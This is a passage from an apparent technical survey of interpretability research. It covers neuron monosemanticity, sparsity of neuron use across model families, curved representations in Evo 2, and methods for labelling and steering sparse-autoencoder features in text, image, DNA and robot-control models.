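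Here g and u are learned weights. If g · x = 2, the first factor is 1.76. With u · x = 3 the activation is 5.28, and with u · x = −3 it is −5.28. The neuron adds its output vector to the stream when the activation is positive and subtracts it when the activation is negative, so the two signs can have quite different effects.

Cammarata attaches many caveats to the 90% and doesn't think the exact score matters much. It changes with depth, with what counts as one thing, and especially with how many weak activations the researcher includes. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. Some of its apparently unrelated activations came just before the word "boat", which the analysis tool missed because it looked only at earlier text. In small samples he examined more closely, about 97% of neurons with strong activations weren't arbitrary mixtures.

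The contrast with the 1.7% from 2023 is also smaller than it looks. According to the Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, that figure includes only neurons for which GPT-4 could write a short description that captured more than half of the variance in their activations. A neuron with one main function can still be excluded, because the description might identify the topic but get the strength of each activation wrong.

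Other researchers had mixed reactions. IBTimes UK reports that Neel Nanda called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks Cammarata's definition of a neuron with one meaning is too loose and that several of the examples still look like neurons with multiple meanings. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considered the essay little more than a hunch. According to the same summary, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that less than 0.01% of leading models' workings are understood. Hilton's figure can be compatible with Cammarata's 90%, because someone could know the main function of nearly every neuron in a network and still be unable to say how thousands of them combine to produce an answer.

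Nanda's point about definitions most undermines the headline number. If an observer can keep broadening a neuron's description until everything fits, nearly every neuron will pass. To rule this out, someone has to write the description first and then check whether it predicts the neuron's behaviour on new text.

### Testing descriptions of neurons

The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 10 November 2026), reports tests of this kind on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts text model in which a router picks a few experts for each word piece. Its five authors, including Cammarata, are all from Goodfire.

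They first asked how many neurons matter at once. For each word piece, they kept the strongest activations in the chosen experts and set the weakest 92.2% to zero. The model's loss rose by 2.9%. If the loss had started at 2.00, it would have risen to 2.058, and the typical probability given to the correct word would have fallen from about 13.5% to 12.8%. Most of a neuron's influence came from its extreme values, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, so a researcher can ignore its weak activations with only a modest effect on the model's predictions. This helps Cammarata's case, because most of the confusing examples occur at weak activations.

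Tigges and colleagues then asked what each neuron does. They traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output, rather than sorting the passages that activate it by topic, and grouped these small circuits into "modes". Most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others. One neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes. They accept that some neurons have several unrelated meanings. They also ran comparisons with random directions, the sort of alternative that Méloux and colleagues ask for.

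Finally, AI agents wrote a short, plain-language description of each neuron, and the team tested the descriptions in three ways. A judge model that had only the description predicted with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would activate on a passage. Replacing the neuron's strong activations with values simulated from its description reversed some of the increase in loss caused by switching the neuron off, achieving 73% of the improvement that a perfect simulation would. The agents also wrote new text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion word pieces.

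The third test is hard to pass with a vague description, because the agent has to produce the right input from scratch. The 95% is less impressive, because the comparison was with random text. The description "American states" would probably separate passages about Colorado from random passages almost as well as "Colorado" would, and only passages about other states, such as Utah or Nevada, would reveal the difference. For SAE features, Lamsiyah and colleagues count tests against close alternatives as stronger evidence. All of these results also come from one text model, studied by a company that sells interpretability.

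### How many neurons one prediction needs

In the LessWrong post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous group inneratom-ai (2026) checked the sparsity result on 23 other open models, which had between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. The group allowed the loss to rise by the same 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep per word piece. Six of the models were mixtures of experts, and the other 17 were dense, meaning that every word piece goes through all the neurons.

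In all four families of dense models, the share of neurons needed fell as the models grew. In Google's Gemma 3 it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the largest Gemma 3 has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed still rose about twentyfold:

| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per word piece | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
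| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

These figures don't refute Cammarata. He expects larger models to have narrower neurons, and a model with narrower neurons could well need more of them for each prediction. But the figures do change what "clean" would mean in practice. A researcher who wanted to explain one word from the largest Gemma 3 would have to account for 286,000 neurons. If 2–4% of those were unexplained, as Cammarata estimates for Qwen3-32B, roughly 6,000 to 11,000 would have no known role in that prediction.

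inneratom-ai also found a possible problem with the choice of a mixture-of-experts model. Suppose the router sends mostly computer code to one expert. Any neuron in that expert will then appear to specialise in code, even if it would respond to plenty of other things. In two such models, the group replaced the router's sorting with k-means, a standard clustering method, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the selectivity therefore came from the sorting. The group hasn't run this check on the model Goodfire used, where the choice of expert depends less on the word piece. It does report that, once you count an expert that is always on and that Goodfire left untouched, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule instead of 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together brings the share down to 12%.

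Other work suggests that the number is much smaller for narrower questions. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features for tracing circuits. A circuit covers only the neurons that affect one chosen output, such as the gap between two possible next words, while the loss in the sparsity test depends on everything the model predicts. An engineer with one specific question may therefore be able to work with neurons even in a large model.

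Superposition would remain even if every neuron had exactly one meaning. Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers, or 458,752 in total, and each one adds its own vector to a residual stream with only 4,096 dimensions. The stream would have to hold 112 meanings per dimension, so their directions would have to overlap. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes this overlap from single neurons responding to unrelated things. The neuron debate is about the MLP layers, so researchers who read the residual stream may still need SAEs or something like them.

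The evidence in this debate comes from image and text models, with InceptionV1 and its retrained versions on one side and GPT-2 XL, the Qwen models and the dense families above on the other. It doesn't show how neurons behave in DNA or robot models. The closest result on robots comes from Häon and colleagues, who tested whether neurons' output vectors in π0 and OpenVLA corresponded to readable words, but didn't count how many functions each neuron had.

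### Curved shapes

Analyzing a model through its neurons or SAE features relies on the assumption that a concept is a single direction that can be stronger or weaker. Some concepts, such as the months of the year, don't fit this well, because no month is the strongest and December is next to January. Researchers have found the months arranged in a loop in language models. A curved shape like this is called a manifold, and distance along it is meaningful. On the loop, March is closer to April than to August.

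SAEs break up such shapes. Suppose the loop lies in a plane and the dictionary has two features at right angles in that plane. A month halfway between them needs both features at strength 0.71, for a penalty of 1.41λ. A third feature pointing straight at that month would incur a penalty of only λ. Training therefore tends to add a separate feature for each stretch of the loop. Features 812 and 90 might be neighbors on the loop, but the dictionary's numbered list of features doesn't record this.

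The most complicated example so far comes from DNA. Goodfire's *Finding the Tree of Life in Evo 2* (2025) describes a search of Evo 2's activations for the evolutionary relationships between more than 2,400 species of bacteria. The reference distances came from an existing database, which measures how far apart two species are by the number of mutations separating their versions of 120 marker genes. The researchers sampled random 4,000-letter stretches covering about 5% of each genome and recorded the activations at layer 24 of 32, where probes for biological groups worked best. They averaged the activations over the last 2,000 letters of each stretch, where the model had seen enough context, to get one vector per species. They sampled each genome separately because the same gene has similar letters in different species, which alone would have made the activations similar.

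To measure distance along the curve, they linked each species to its 27 nearest neighbours, the smallest number that connected them all, and added up the angles along the shortest chain of links between two species. This total can be much larger than the direct angle. For example, if five points lie on a circle at 0°, 60°, 120°, 180° and 240°, with links only between points 60° apart, the chain from the first to the last is 240° long, but the direct angle is only 120°. In Evo 2, the distances along the chains rose in step with evolutionary distance except at the largest distances. Nearly all the exceptions involved Mycoplasmatales, bacteria with no cell walls and very small genomes.

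Goodfire then looked for a flat version of the same map in Evo 2's activations. Similarly, a language model might store the latitude and longitude of cities on a plane and their languages and cultures in other directions. The researchers trained a projection from the activations down to ten dimensions, so that angles between species matched their evolutionary distances. The correlation was 0.98, and the ten dimensions contained about 70% of the variation between species. When they held out whole branches of the tree, about 20% of the species, the correlation for those species was about 0.9, which suggests some overfitting but is still a strong result.

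It is less clear what the ten dimensions encode. Species differ in simple letter statistics, such as how much G and C their DNA contains, and related species inherit similar ones. A standard prediction method using only the frequencies of combinations of up to four letters reproduced the ten dimensions with a correlation of about 0.9, so much of the tree may come from statistics that a biologist could compute without Evo 2. Tracking these statistics could still help the model predict DNA. Goodfire suggests that Evo 2 infers the species from the DNA it has already read in order to predict the rest, which fits the finding that it needs several thousand letters to recognise the ciliate genetic code. These experiments show that the map exists in the activations, but they don't test whether Evo 2 uses it.

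The researchers also needed the existing tree to train the projection, so the search depended on already knowing the answer. Goodfire acknowledges that the work took substantial manual effort. It wants methods that find curved shapes without labels, and it says that current methods such as SAEs don't capture these shapes well. Such a method would matter more than the tree to a customer who hopes to discover something unknown in a DNA model.

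In *the world inside neural networks* (2026), Goodfire collects many more examples of curved structure and calls the evidence for it "abundant and undeniable". Language models have loops for weekdays and months, and smooth curves for years in history and for a character's position within a line of text. Image models arrange colours on smooth surfaces by hue, saturation and lightness, and their activations reproduce the spatial arrangement of objects. Other examples are the bacterial tree and a curve in an epigenomic model, which reads chemical marks on DNA. Goodfire says this curve revealed a previously unknown class of Alzheimer's biomarkers.

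The evidence for curved shapes is good in text and image models, where several groups have found them independently. It is thinner in DNA models, where the main examples are Goodfire's own. Robot control would be a natural place to look, because joints rotate, and an angle just below 360° is almost the same as one just above 0°. A robot policy that stored the angle along a single direction would put these two positions at opposite ends, while a loop would put them together. Finding a loop there would be weak evidence that the policy has anything in common with Evo 2, since each model's shape could follow from its data.

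### Repeating the neuron tests on DNA and robot models

The sparsity test is the easiest of these to repeat on other models. It needs no labels and no second network, and CLIP, Evo 2, OpenVLA and π0.5 all have MLP layers. Evo 2 has the same kind of loss as a text model, so the code would need few changes. But the allowed 2.9% rise in loss would mean something different. Guessing evenly among the four DNA letters gives a loss of 2 bits. If Evo 2's loss on some stretch of genome is 1.9 bits, a 2.9% rise takes it to about 1.955, more than halfway to guessing. A DNA model might therefore appear to need very few neurons only because its loss was already close to that of guessing.

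π0.5's action expert has no next-word loss at all. A researcher could use the squared gap between the predicted movement and a human demonstration, or run full rollouts and count successes. These could give very different answers, because small errors in movement add up over a rollout. The choice of task matters too: when Grant and colleagues switched off one layer of SmolVLA's action expert, longer tasks suffered far more than the object-handling ones. Anyone who wants to state how many neurons a robot policy needs will have to specify the tasks as well.

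## Naming what a unit detects when people cannot read the data

Each unit, whether a neuron or a feature of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), starts out as a numbered entry in a list. A person or program has to work out what makes it respond, describe that in a label, and check the label. This is easiest for text, because people and programs can both read the inputs.

### Text: a language model writes the label

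A large dictionary has too many features for people to label by hand, so researchers use a language model. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) describe the basic procedure in *Position*. Researchers collect texts that activate a feature strongly and texts that activate it weakly, show both sets to a language model, and ask which concept the strongly activating texts share. To check the answer, they have a language model mark which texts in a sample contain that concept, then compare its marks with the feature's activations.

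One feature from an SAE trained on news headlines received the label "Protests or actions of dissent". It activates on a headline about why people in Mexico are taking to the streets, even though the headline doesn't contain the word "protest". Another feature, labelled "Byzantine Empire", activates on passages in English, French and Spanish. A language model can recognise what these texts share because it already knows the idiom and the languages. A good label therefore depends on the labeller's knowledge as well as on the feature.

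Even here, the score should be compared with a baseline. Suppose the protest feature is active on 20 of 100 new headlines. The judge marks 22 headlines as being about protest, including 18 of those 20. It has missed 2 and wrongly marked 4, so it agrees with the feature on 94 of the 100 headlines. A judge that marked no headlines would agree on 80.

A sensible feature can also score badly because the labeller described it clumsily. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) offers two scorers that don't need a description. In intruder detection, a judge sees several examples that activate the feature and one that doesn't, and must pick the odd one out. The other scorer turns the examples into vectors and checks whether those that activate the feature lie close together. The first still needs a judge that understands the examples, and the second needs a network that does.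 Few people could spot the odd one out among five strings of DNA, though almost anyone could spot a recipe among headlines about protests.

### Images: people can look, but may pick the wrong name

People can label an image feature by looking at the pictures that activate it, and this usually works for simple objects. Abstract properties such as pose are easier to get wrong. Suppose the 16 pictures that most strongly activate a feature in CLIP all show dogs lying on rugs. The feature could respond to dogs, to animals lying down, to rugs, or to photographs taken from above. A person will probably write "dog", because that is the most obvious thing in the pictures. To distinguish these possibilities, they would need to see how the feature responds to pictures outside the top 16, such as standing dogs, sleeping cats and empty rugs.

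Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, avoid the naming problem by asking only whether a unit's pictures resemble each other. Their score is an average similarity over all pairs of different pictures, weighted by how strongly both pictures activate the unit:

score = sum of (aₙ × aₘ × sₙₘ) / sum of (aₙ × aₘ)

Here aₙ is how strongly picture n activates the unit, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and sₙₘ is the similarity of pictures n and m according to a separate image network, DINOv2. For example, suppose two koala pictures activate a unit at 1 and 0.8 and a picture of a phone activates it at 0.5. If the koalas have a similarity of 0.9 and each has a similarity of 0.1 to the phone, the score is (0.72 + 0.05 + 0.04) / 1.7, or about 0.48. If the phone didn't activate the unit, the score would be 0.9. (The formula printed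 in the paper divides by the number of pairs instead. A feature that responds to only a few pictures could then never get near 1, as many of the reported ones do, so the team almost certainly computed the weighted average.)

The researchers then checked the score against people's judgement. They showed pairs of image grids to 71 workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Each grid held the 16 pictures that most strongly activated one unit, and workers were asked, "Which set of images looks more similar and focused on the same thing?" Each of the 1,000 pairs received three answers, and the majority agreed with the score in 79.0% of cases, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Agreement clearly rose with the difference between the two units' scores, from 55.7% when they differed by less than 0.1 to 93.5% when they differed by 0.8 to 0.9. The exact figure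 for that last group, which had 63 pairs, is uncertain because the paper's appendix lists it as 100%.

The study is good evidence that the score matches people's sense of similarity. It doesn't show that people can name the features, because nobody asked the workers to name them. In the dog example, the workers would correctly judge the 16 pictures to be very similar, but the label could still be wrong.

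The score could also undervalue features that are hard to name. A feature for crouching might respond to a crouching person, a cat about to jump and a frog. DINOv2 would probably represent those pictures quite differently, so a precise pose feature would get a low score. Pach and colleagues report a related effect for broad concepts. They trained an SAE on photographs of plants and animals, with five nested groups ranging from a few general features to many specific ones. The most general group averaged 0.06 and the most specific 0.24. A feature for mammals may be as real as one for koalas, but the pictures it responds to vary more.

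Absolute scores also depend on the network that compares the pictures. With DINOv2, CLIP's original neurons averaged about 0.01, and the SAE features averaged at most 0.23, although the best ones reached 1.00. With a smaller version of CLIP, the original neurons averaged 0.48 and the SAE features at most 0.63. The SAE features scored higher with both networks, but a score of 0.5 would be impressive with DINOv2 and ordinary with the smaller CLIP.

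For the plants and animals, the researchers could also take names from the tree that biologists use to classify species. For each feature, they took the 16 pictures that activated it most strongly and found how far down the tree each pair of species still shared a branch. Specific features tended to sit lower in the tree than general ones, though not at every step. Matching features to names in a catalogue that experts have already made is the main way of labelling features in models of DNA.

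### DNA: matching features to annotations

To label a feature in a DNA model, a researcher can record where it is active along a genome, compare those positions with each kind of annotation, such as exons or binding sites, and give the feature the name of the annotation it matches best. The usual measures of a match are precision, recall and F1:

Precision = letters where the feature is active inside the annotation / all letters where it is active

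Recall = letters where the feature is active inside the annotation / all letters in the annotation

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a feature is active at 1,000 DNA letters, 800 of which lie inside exons, and the exons cover 4,000 letters in total. Its precision is 800/1,000, or 0.8, and its recall is 800/4,000, or 0.2. F1, which is low whenever precision or recall is low, is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.32. The feature misses four-fifths of the exon letters, which precision alone would not show.

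Whether 0.32 is a fair score depends on where the 800 letters are. If the 4,000 letters form 20 exons of 200 letters each, and the feature is active on the first 40 letters of every exon, then it has found all 20 exons, and "start of an exon" might be a better name for it. InterPLM, which applied SAEs to protein models, introduced a version of F1 called domain-F1, in which a region counts as found if the feature is active anywhere inside it. With domain-F1, recall rises from 0.2 to 1, and the score rises from 0.32 to 0.89. If the feature instead covered four exons completely and was inactive on the other 16, domain-F1 would still be 0.32. Studies that use different versions of F1 can therefore reach quite different conclusions about the same feature.

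A feature's strength is a continuous number, so researchers also have to choose a threshold above which the feature counts as active. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Structure in Small Gene Language Models* (2025) uses a threshold of 0.15. It studies HyenaDNA, a compact model trained on the human genome, and compares features with known sites on chromosome 14 where proteins called transcription factors attach to DNA and turn genes on or off. A higher threshold usually raises precision and lowers recall, so a feature's F1 score depends on the threshold.

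F1 also depends on how common the annotation is. Protein-coding genes take up roughly 88% of the genome of the bacterium *E. coli*, so a useless feature that was active at every letter would have a precision of 0.88, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.94 for "coding sequence". In the human genome, which is only about 1.5% coding sequence, the same feature would have an F1 of 0.03. A high F1 for a common annotation in bacteria means little unless the researcher also reports what a constantly active feature would score.

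### What the genomic studies found

The best-known example is the SAE that Goodfire trained with the Arc Institute on the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2. Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2* describes a BatchTopK SAE, which keeps a fixed number of feature activations across a whole batch instead of at each position. With an average of 50 features per letter and a batch of 1,000 letters, it keeps the 50,000 strongest activations, so a letter in a complicated region might use 100 and a letter in a repetitive region only 10. Half the training data came from prokaryotes, such as bacteria, and half from eukaryotes, such as plants and animals.

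Goodfire trained SAEs on several layers of Evo 2 and focused on layer 26 of 32, because its features looked the most biologically interesting on first inspection. The company usually chooses earlier layers in language models. Its tentative explanation for the difference is that Evo 2 predicts one of only a few possible letters, so it needs few layers to turn the patterns it has detected into a prediction.

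The team matched features to coding sequences, RNA molecules that help build proteins, and prophages (viral genomes inserted into bacterial chromosomes). Some features matched helices and sheets in the folded proteins that the DNA codes for, although the model received only DNA letters. Goodfire used domain-F1 to compare features with known biology on a large scale.

*LAMBDA*, a benchmark for finding prophages, tested one of these labels on new data. It ran Evo 2 and the published SAE on all the genomes in its test set and recorded the activations of feature 19,746, the prophage feature. The feature activated cleanly in the prophage regions of some genomes, but in others it produced a noisy background signal or a few activations unrelated to prophages. *LAMBDA* grouped the activations into regions and scored them with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for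 a perfect match. A constantly active feature can't inflate this score. The prophage feature averaged 0.636, compared with 0.680 for a classifier trained on Evo 2 to find prophages.

That is a good result for a feature found without labels, since the classifier used them. It also suggests that "prophage" is an incomplete description, because a feature that detected exactly prophages would work about equally well in every genome. Results on text are similar. Peng and colleagues describe an evaluation on 113 classification tasks in which classifiers built on SAE features did not beat classifiers built directly on the activations of the language model Gemma 2.

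*Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* (ICML 2026) is a more systematic study of Evo 2. It built a benchmark of human genomic annotations and found SAE features easier to interpret than the model's raw embeddings in 42 of 55 evaluations. F1 was above 0.7 in only 26 of the 55, so for many human annotations no single feature is a close match.

SAE features from intermediate layers did particularly well in that study, while Goodfire used layer 26, which it calls relatively late. The best layer may depend on which annotations a researcher tests. Training the SAE on several species and on longer stretches of DNA also improved its match with human annotations. Someone who trains an SAE on human DNA alone, in short pieces to save computing, could conclude that Evo 2 lacks a concept that a better SAE would have recovered.

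Any such advantage for SAE features may come partly from chance matches, because a dictionary often has several times more features than the activation has entries. Choosing the best feature for each annotation on some chromosomes and calculating its F1 on others would remove much of this effect.

*Hidden State Genomics* trained SAEs on all 24 layers of a 500-million-parameter version of Nucleotide Transformer, because benchmarks had raised doubts about what such models encode. It assigned labels by correlation, which can take into account how strongly a feature responds, whereas F1 treats a barely active feature and a very active one alike.

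*Decode-gLM* found features for more than 100 kinds of annotation in Nucleotide Transformer. It also checked a model with random weights and confirmed that the features were learned during training. The check matters because Heap and colleagues found that SAEs on untrained language models can produce features that look interpretable. *Decode-gLM* also trained a second SAE on the directions of the first. This "meta-SAE" grouped related features, including several for different parts of HIV, under a more abstract one.

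Some features are easier to describe than to name. *Learning monosemantic features in multitask DNA regulatory sequence models* applies SAEs to the early layers of Borzoi, a model that predicts gene activity from DNA. Many of these features respond to short patterns, which biologists summarise in a position weight matrix, a table of how often each letter appears at each place. If 90 of a feature's 100 strongest sequences have T at the first place and 95 have A at the second, the table records those frequencies, and anyone can compare it with catalogues of known binding sites. If the pattern isn't in a catalogue, the table still describes it precisely. This works only for features with a short, fixed pattern, and not for a feature that responds to a whole prophage.

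Some biological models learn from measurements of gene activity in individual cells instead of DNA letters. The blog post *Sparse Autoencoders for Single-Cell Models* describes SAEs on every layer of two such models, Geneformer and scGPT. Describing features is easier here in one respect, because genes have names, so a feature can at least be described by the genes that activate it most.

The resulting atlas has 82,525 features for Geneformer and 24,527 for scGPT. *Sparse Autoencoders for Single-Cell Models* reports that 99.8% of them are invisible to singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard method for finding the main directions in data, and takes this as a sign of massive superposition. The comparison is weaker than it sounds because Geneformer's activations have 1,152 numbers, so SVD can return at most 1,152 directions per layer, while the atlas has about 4,600 features per layer.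 At least three-quarters of the features would have no SVD direction of their own even if every feature were meaningless. The 99.8% figure shows that the two methods give different results, but it does not show that the extra features describe real biology.

### Annotations can't certify an unknown feature

All of these labels come from known biology. F1 scores against them can test whether a model has learned that biology, but they can't help much with extracting "previously hidden biological knowledge" from models like Evo 2, which Goodfire also hopes to do.

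For example, suppose biologists have marked 4,000 letters in a region as exons, and another 1,000 letters there belong to undiscovered exons. A feature that is active on all 5,000 letters has a precision of 0.8, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.89 against the annotations. A feature that is active on the 4,000 known letters and on 1,000 letters of meaningless repeats has the same scores, even though the first feature has found new exons and the second has made 1,000 mistakes. A feature that is active only on the undiscovered exons has an F1 of 0, as does one that is active only on the repeats.

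Selection makes this worse. Goodfire chose layer 26 because its features looked biologically interesting, and people are more likely to find features interesting when they recognise them. Arc Institute's *Evo Mechanistic Interpretability Visualizer*, which lets anyone browse features across 100 bacterial genomes, displays features that correspond to known concepts and ranks them by how accurately they classify. This is a sensible way to introduce the tool, but visitors may conclude that most features in the dictionary correspond to known concepts.

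Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are most useful for discovering unknown concepts, even though simpler methods often beat them at detecting or changing known ones. By "unknown" they mean that the researcher couldn't have specified in advance which concept would answer the question, so the concept itself may be familiar. In their example, a researcher learns that surprise predicts clicks on headlines, but already knew what surprise was and could recognise it in the texts. Their argument therefore offers less reason for optimism about DNA than it first appears to, because a biologist looking for something missing from every database can't rely on recognising it.

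*Decode-gLM* shows that a known label can reveal something new about a model's training data. One feature in Nucleotide Transformer matched an enhancer from cytomegalovirus (CMV), a common human virus, even though the model's developers had excluded viral genomes from its training data. The researchers traced the signal to contamination in the reference databases. Laboratories often use the CMV enhancer in engineered DNA, which is one way it could have got into supposedly non-viral genomes. In this case, the researchers could check the label against an independent list of what the training data was supposed to contain.

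Mismatches with annotations can also be informative. Bacteria keep short pieces of viral DNA in their CRISPR arrays, which help them recognise viruses they have met before. A feature that responded to viral DNA in general would also be active on those pieces, and a comparison with prophage annotations alone would count them as errors, lowering the feature's precision. Goodfire lists prophages and CRISPR elements together as virus-derived sequences. That name is better than "prophage", but a person had to think of it.

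Tool builders are often cautious about naming what a unit detects. *Genome-Factory* (2025), a software library for genomic models, includes an SAE module that fits a regression between features and outside measurements, such as whether a short pattern is present or the result of an experiment. It describes the module as an initial step rather than a fully validated tool for discovery. The possible measurements include sequence length, and a feature that tracks length could have a clear label but no biological meaning.

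Researchers can avoid this circularity, but it takes longer. Biologists add annotations every year, so a researcher could label features with an old version of a database and test whether the features' unexplained activations match entries added later. Laboratory experiments are the strongest test because they don't depend on any catalogue. Retraining the SAE can at least rule out features that don't reappear. None of these checks is as automatic as labelling text features, so a toolkit that produces thousands of text labels overnight would produce mostly candidate labels for a genome.

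### Robots: tying features to moments of movement

People can't read the output of a robot-control model either, but they can watch what the robot does. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces the passages of text used in automated labelling with moments in a rollout. The experiments use OpenVLA and π0.5 in the LIBERO simulator.

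They first reduce each rollout to about four to seven keyframes. An existing algorithm finds the smallest set of points on the path of the robot's hand such that straight lines between them stay close to the real path. If the hand moves straight to a bowl and then straight up, a single line from start to end would cut the corner, so the algorithm adds a point at the bowl. The researchers then cluster similar keyframes within each task, using the camera images, hand position, gripper state and progress through the task. They keep clusters that appear in at least half of the task's rollouts and call these events.

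Next they look for features whose strength changes at the events. In a short window around each keyframe, they subtract the feature's average and compare the remainder with three shapes: a spike, a step up and a step down. A feature with strengths 0, 0, 3, 0, 0 matches the spike. A constant feature, however strong, becomes all zeros after the subtraction and gets no score. The method defines events without using the SAE, which avoids one kind of circularity. If researchers chose events by looking at where features were active, the features would be sure to match them.

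To test whether the ranking finds features that matter, the team set top-ranked features to zero one at a time and ran the robot again. For comparison, they did the same with the features that had the highest average strength near events, those with the highest average over the whole task, and random active features. The table gives the change in success rate, in percentage points, averaged over the top few features in each ranking.

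| Place in the model | Normal success | Event-aligned | Strongest near events | Strongest overall | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 68.0% | −19.2 | −4.2 | −4.5 | +0.7 |
| π0.5, PaliGemma, layer 11 | 96.8% | −2.7 | −2.2 | −2.8 | −1.0 |
| π0.5, action expert, layer 11 | 96.4% | −96.4 | −96.2 | −96.4 | −8.1 |

On OpenVLA the events clearly helped, and three features accounted for nearly all of the drop. On π0.5 the events made little difference. Removing one feature from PaliGemma hardly affected the robot, while removing any highly ranked feature from the action expert made the robot fail almost every time. Such a feature is probably important, but the failures don't show what it detects.

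Jin and colleagues also found that the robot failed more often when SAE reconstructions replaced OpenVLA's activations. At layer 16, the reconstruction captured 99.9% of the variation in the activations, but the robot never succeeded. At layer 31, it succeeded 34.8% of the time, about half its normal rate. The researchers think small errors push OpenVLA into the wrong movement bins and then add up over a rollout. For the tests in the table, they therefore kept the original activation and added only the change in a feature.

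The events have readable names, at least for OpenVLA. A vision-language model looked at example keyframes and labeled each cluster with a short phrase and a phase, such as approach, grasp or release. These names describe the events, not the features, and the researchers didn't use them in the ranking. They write that the meaning of individual features "remains unclear". Removing the features chosen for one task reduced success on other tasks by nearly the same amount, which suggests that many of the features take part in general movement. The method also detects events only from the path of the hand, so it would miss an object slipping out of the gripper if the hand kept moving as planned.

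Of the features the team strengthened, one random feature in the action expert made the robot lift a bowl 6.1 centimetres higher on average, and one from the rankings made it lift a bowl 7.2 centimetres higher in another task. The robot completed every trial at those settings. The random feature's specific effect suggests that the rankings miss some features worth naming.

Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, start from a feature and label it by looking through robot videos to see when it is active. They count a feature as interpretable if its activity consistently coincides with an event or visual state that a person can identify. Of 120 randomly chosen features from π0.5 and OpenVLA, 95 (79%) met this criterion.

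That share is high, but many of those features were tied to one particular recording. Suppose a feature is active throughout the episodes in which a robot reaches for a mug in one kitchen, and nowhere else. A person can describe when it is active, so it is interpretable, but it may only represent that kitchen. Swann and colleagues call such features memorised. A general feature responds briefly to the same kind of event in many scenes. One general feature in π0.5 switched on when the robot grasped an object and again when it put the object down, so it was active twice in tasks with one object and four times in tasks with two.

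The researchers trained a small classifier to sort thousands of features into these two groups. For the LIBERO data it is

P(general) = σ(−4.20 + 1.89o + 1.80c + 0.52a − 0.36r),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Here o is how many times the feature switches on in an episode where it is active, c is the share of episodes in which it is active, a is its typical peak strength, and r is how long it stays on, as a share of the episode. A feature with o = 2, c = 0.99, a = 1 and r = 0.1 has an 86% probability of being general. One with o = 1, c = 0.02, a = 1 and r = 0.8 has 11%.

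By this measure, 97% of the features in π0.5's PaliGemma network and 99.6% of those in OpenVLA were memorised after training on LIBERO. For π0.5, the share fell to 89% after training on DROID, a more varied collection with 1,545 tasks, compared with LIBERO's 130. The high share of memorised features fits the earlier example, in which π0.5 went for the familiar object instead of the one in the instruction.

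The exact percentages are less reliable than the comparison. Swann and colleagues trained each classifier on only 30 features that they had labelled by hand, and they left out any feature they found ambiguous. The LIBERO classifier got all 30 examples right when they tested it on each in turn, but a perfect score on 30 examples is compatible with an error rate of up to about 10%. In one layer, it classified 32 of 2,044 features as general, and mistaking 1% of the memorised features for general ones would produce about 20 of those 32. The researchers also say that features lie on a spectrum, and they recommend comparing the shares between models and datasets rather than reading them as absolute numbers.

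Even the clearest robot labels can be slightly off. One general feature in the DROID model was labeled "open gripper over target" because it was active when the target object was visible between the gripper's open jaws. It was also active early in some episodes, when the gripper passed over other objects on its way. "Something between the open jaws" would fit both cases, and it describes what the camera sees instead of what the robot is trying to do. Deciding between the two labels would require showing the robot many objects that aren't its target.

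Another feature was active when the robot's hand was lined up above an object just before a grasp. When Swann and colleagues strengthened it in three tasks, the robot went to the right object and hovered above it without picking it up. This supports the feature's name better than its match with the videos does, because a mislabelled feature would be unlikely to produce that behaviour.

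## Changing behaviour from the inside: text, images, DNA and robot arms

Strengthening the hovering feature in π0.5 tested whether its name was accurate, but developers also change activations to get the behaviour itself. They may want a chatbot to stay on one subject, an image generator to put a lion in one corner, or a robot to keep its hand low. This steering needs only a place to read and write activations, so nearly the same code runs on text, image, DNA and robot models. The models differ far more in how people check whether steering worked and in the resources each attempt requires.

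### Adding a direction and clamping a feature

Most steering uses one of two formulas:

Adding: x′ = x + αd

Clamping: x′ = x + (c − f)d

Here x is the activation at one position, d is a direction of length one, and f is the feature's current strength at that position. Adding raises the strength by α, while clamping sets it to c. Grant and colleagues instead multiply the strength by α, which gives x′ = x + (α − 1)fd. All these formulas keep the part of x that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can't reconstruct.

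They behave differently where the feature is inactive. Suppose a feature has strength 2 at one position and 0 at the next, and a researcher wants to bring the 2 up to 5:

| Intervention | Strength where it was 2 | Strength where it was 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Add 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Clamp to 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Multiply by 2.5 | 5 | 0 |

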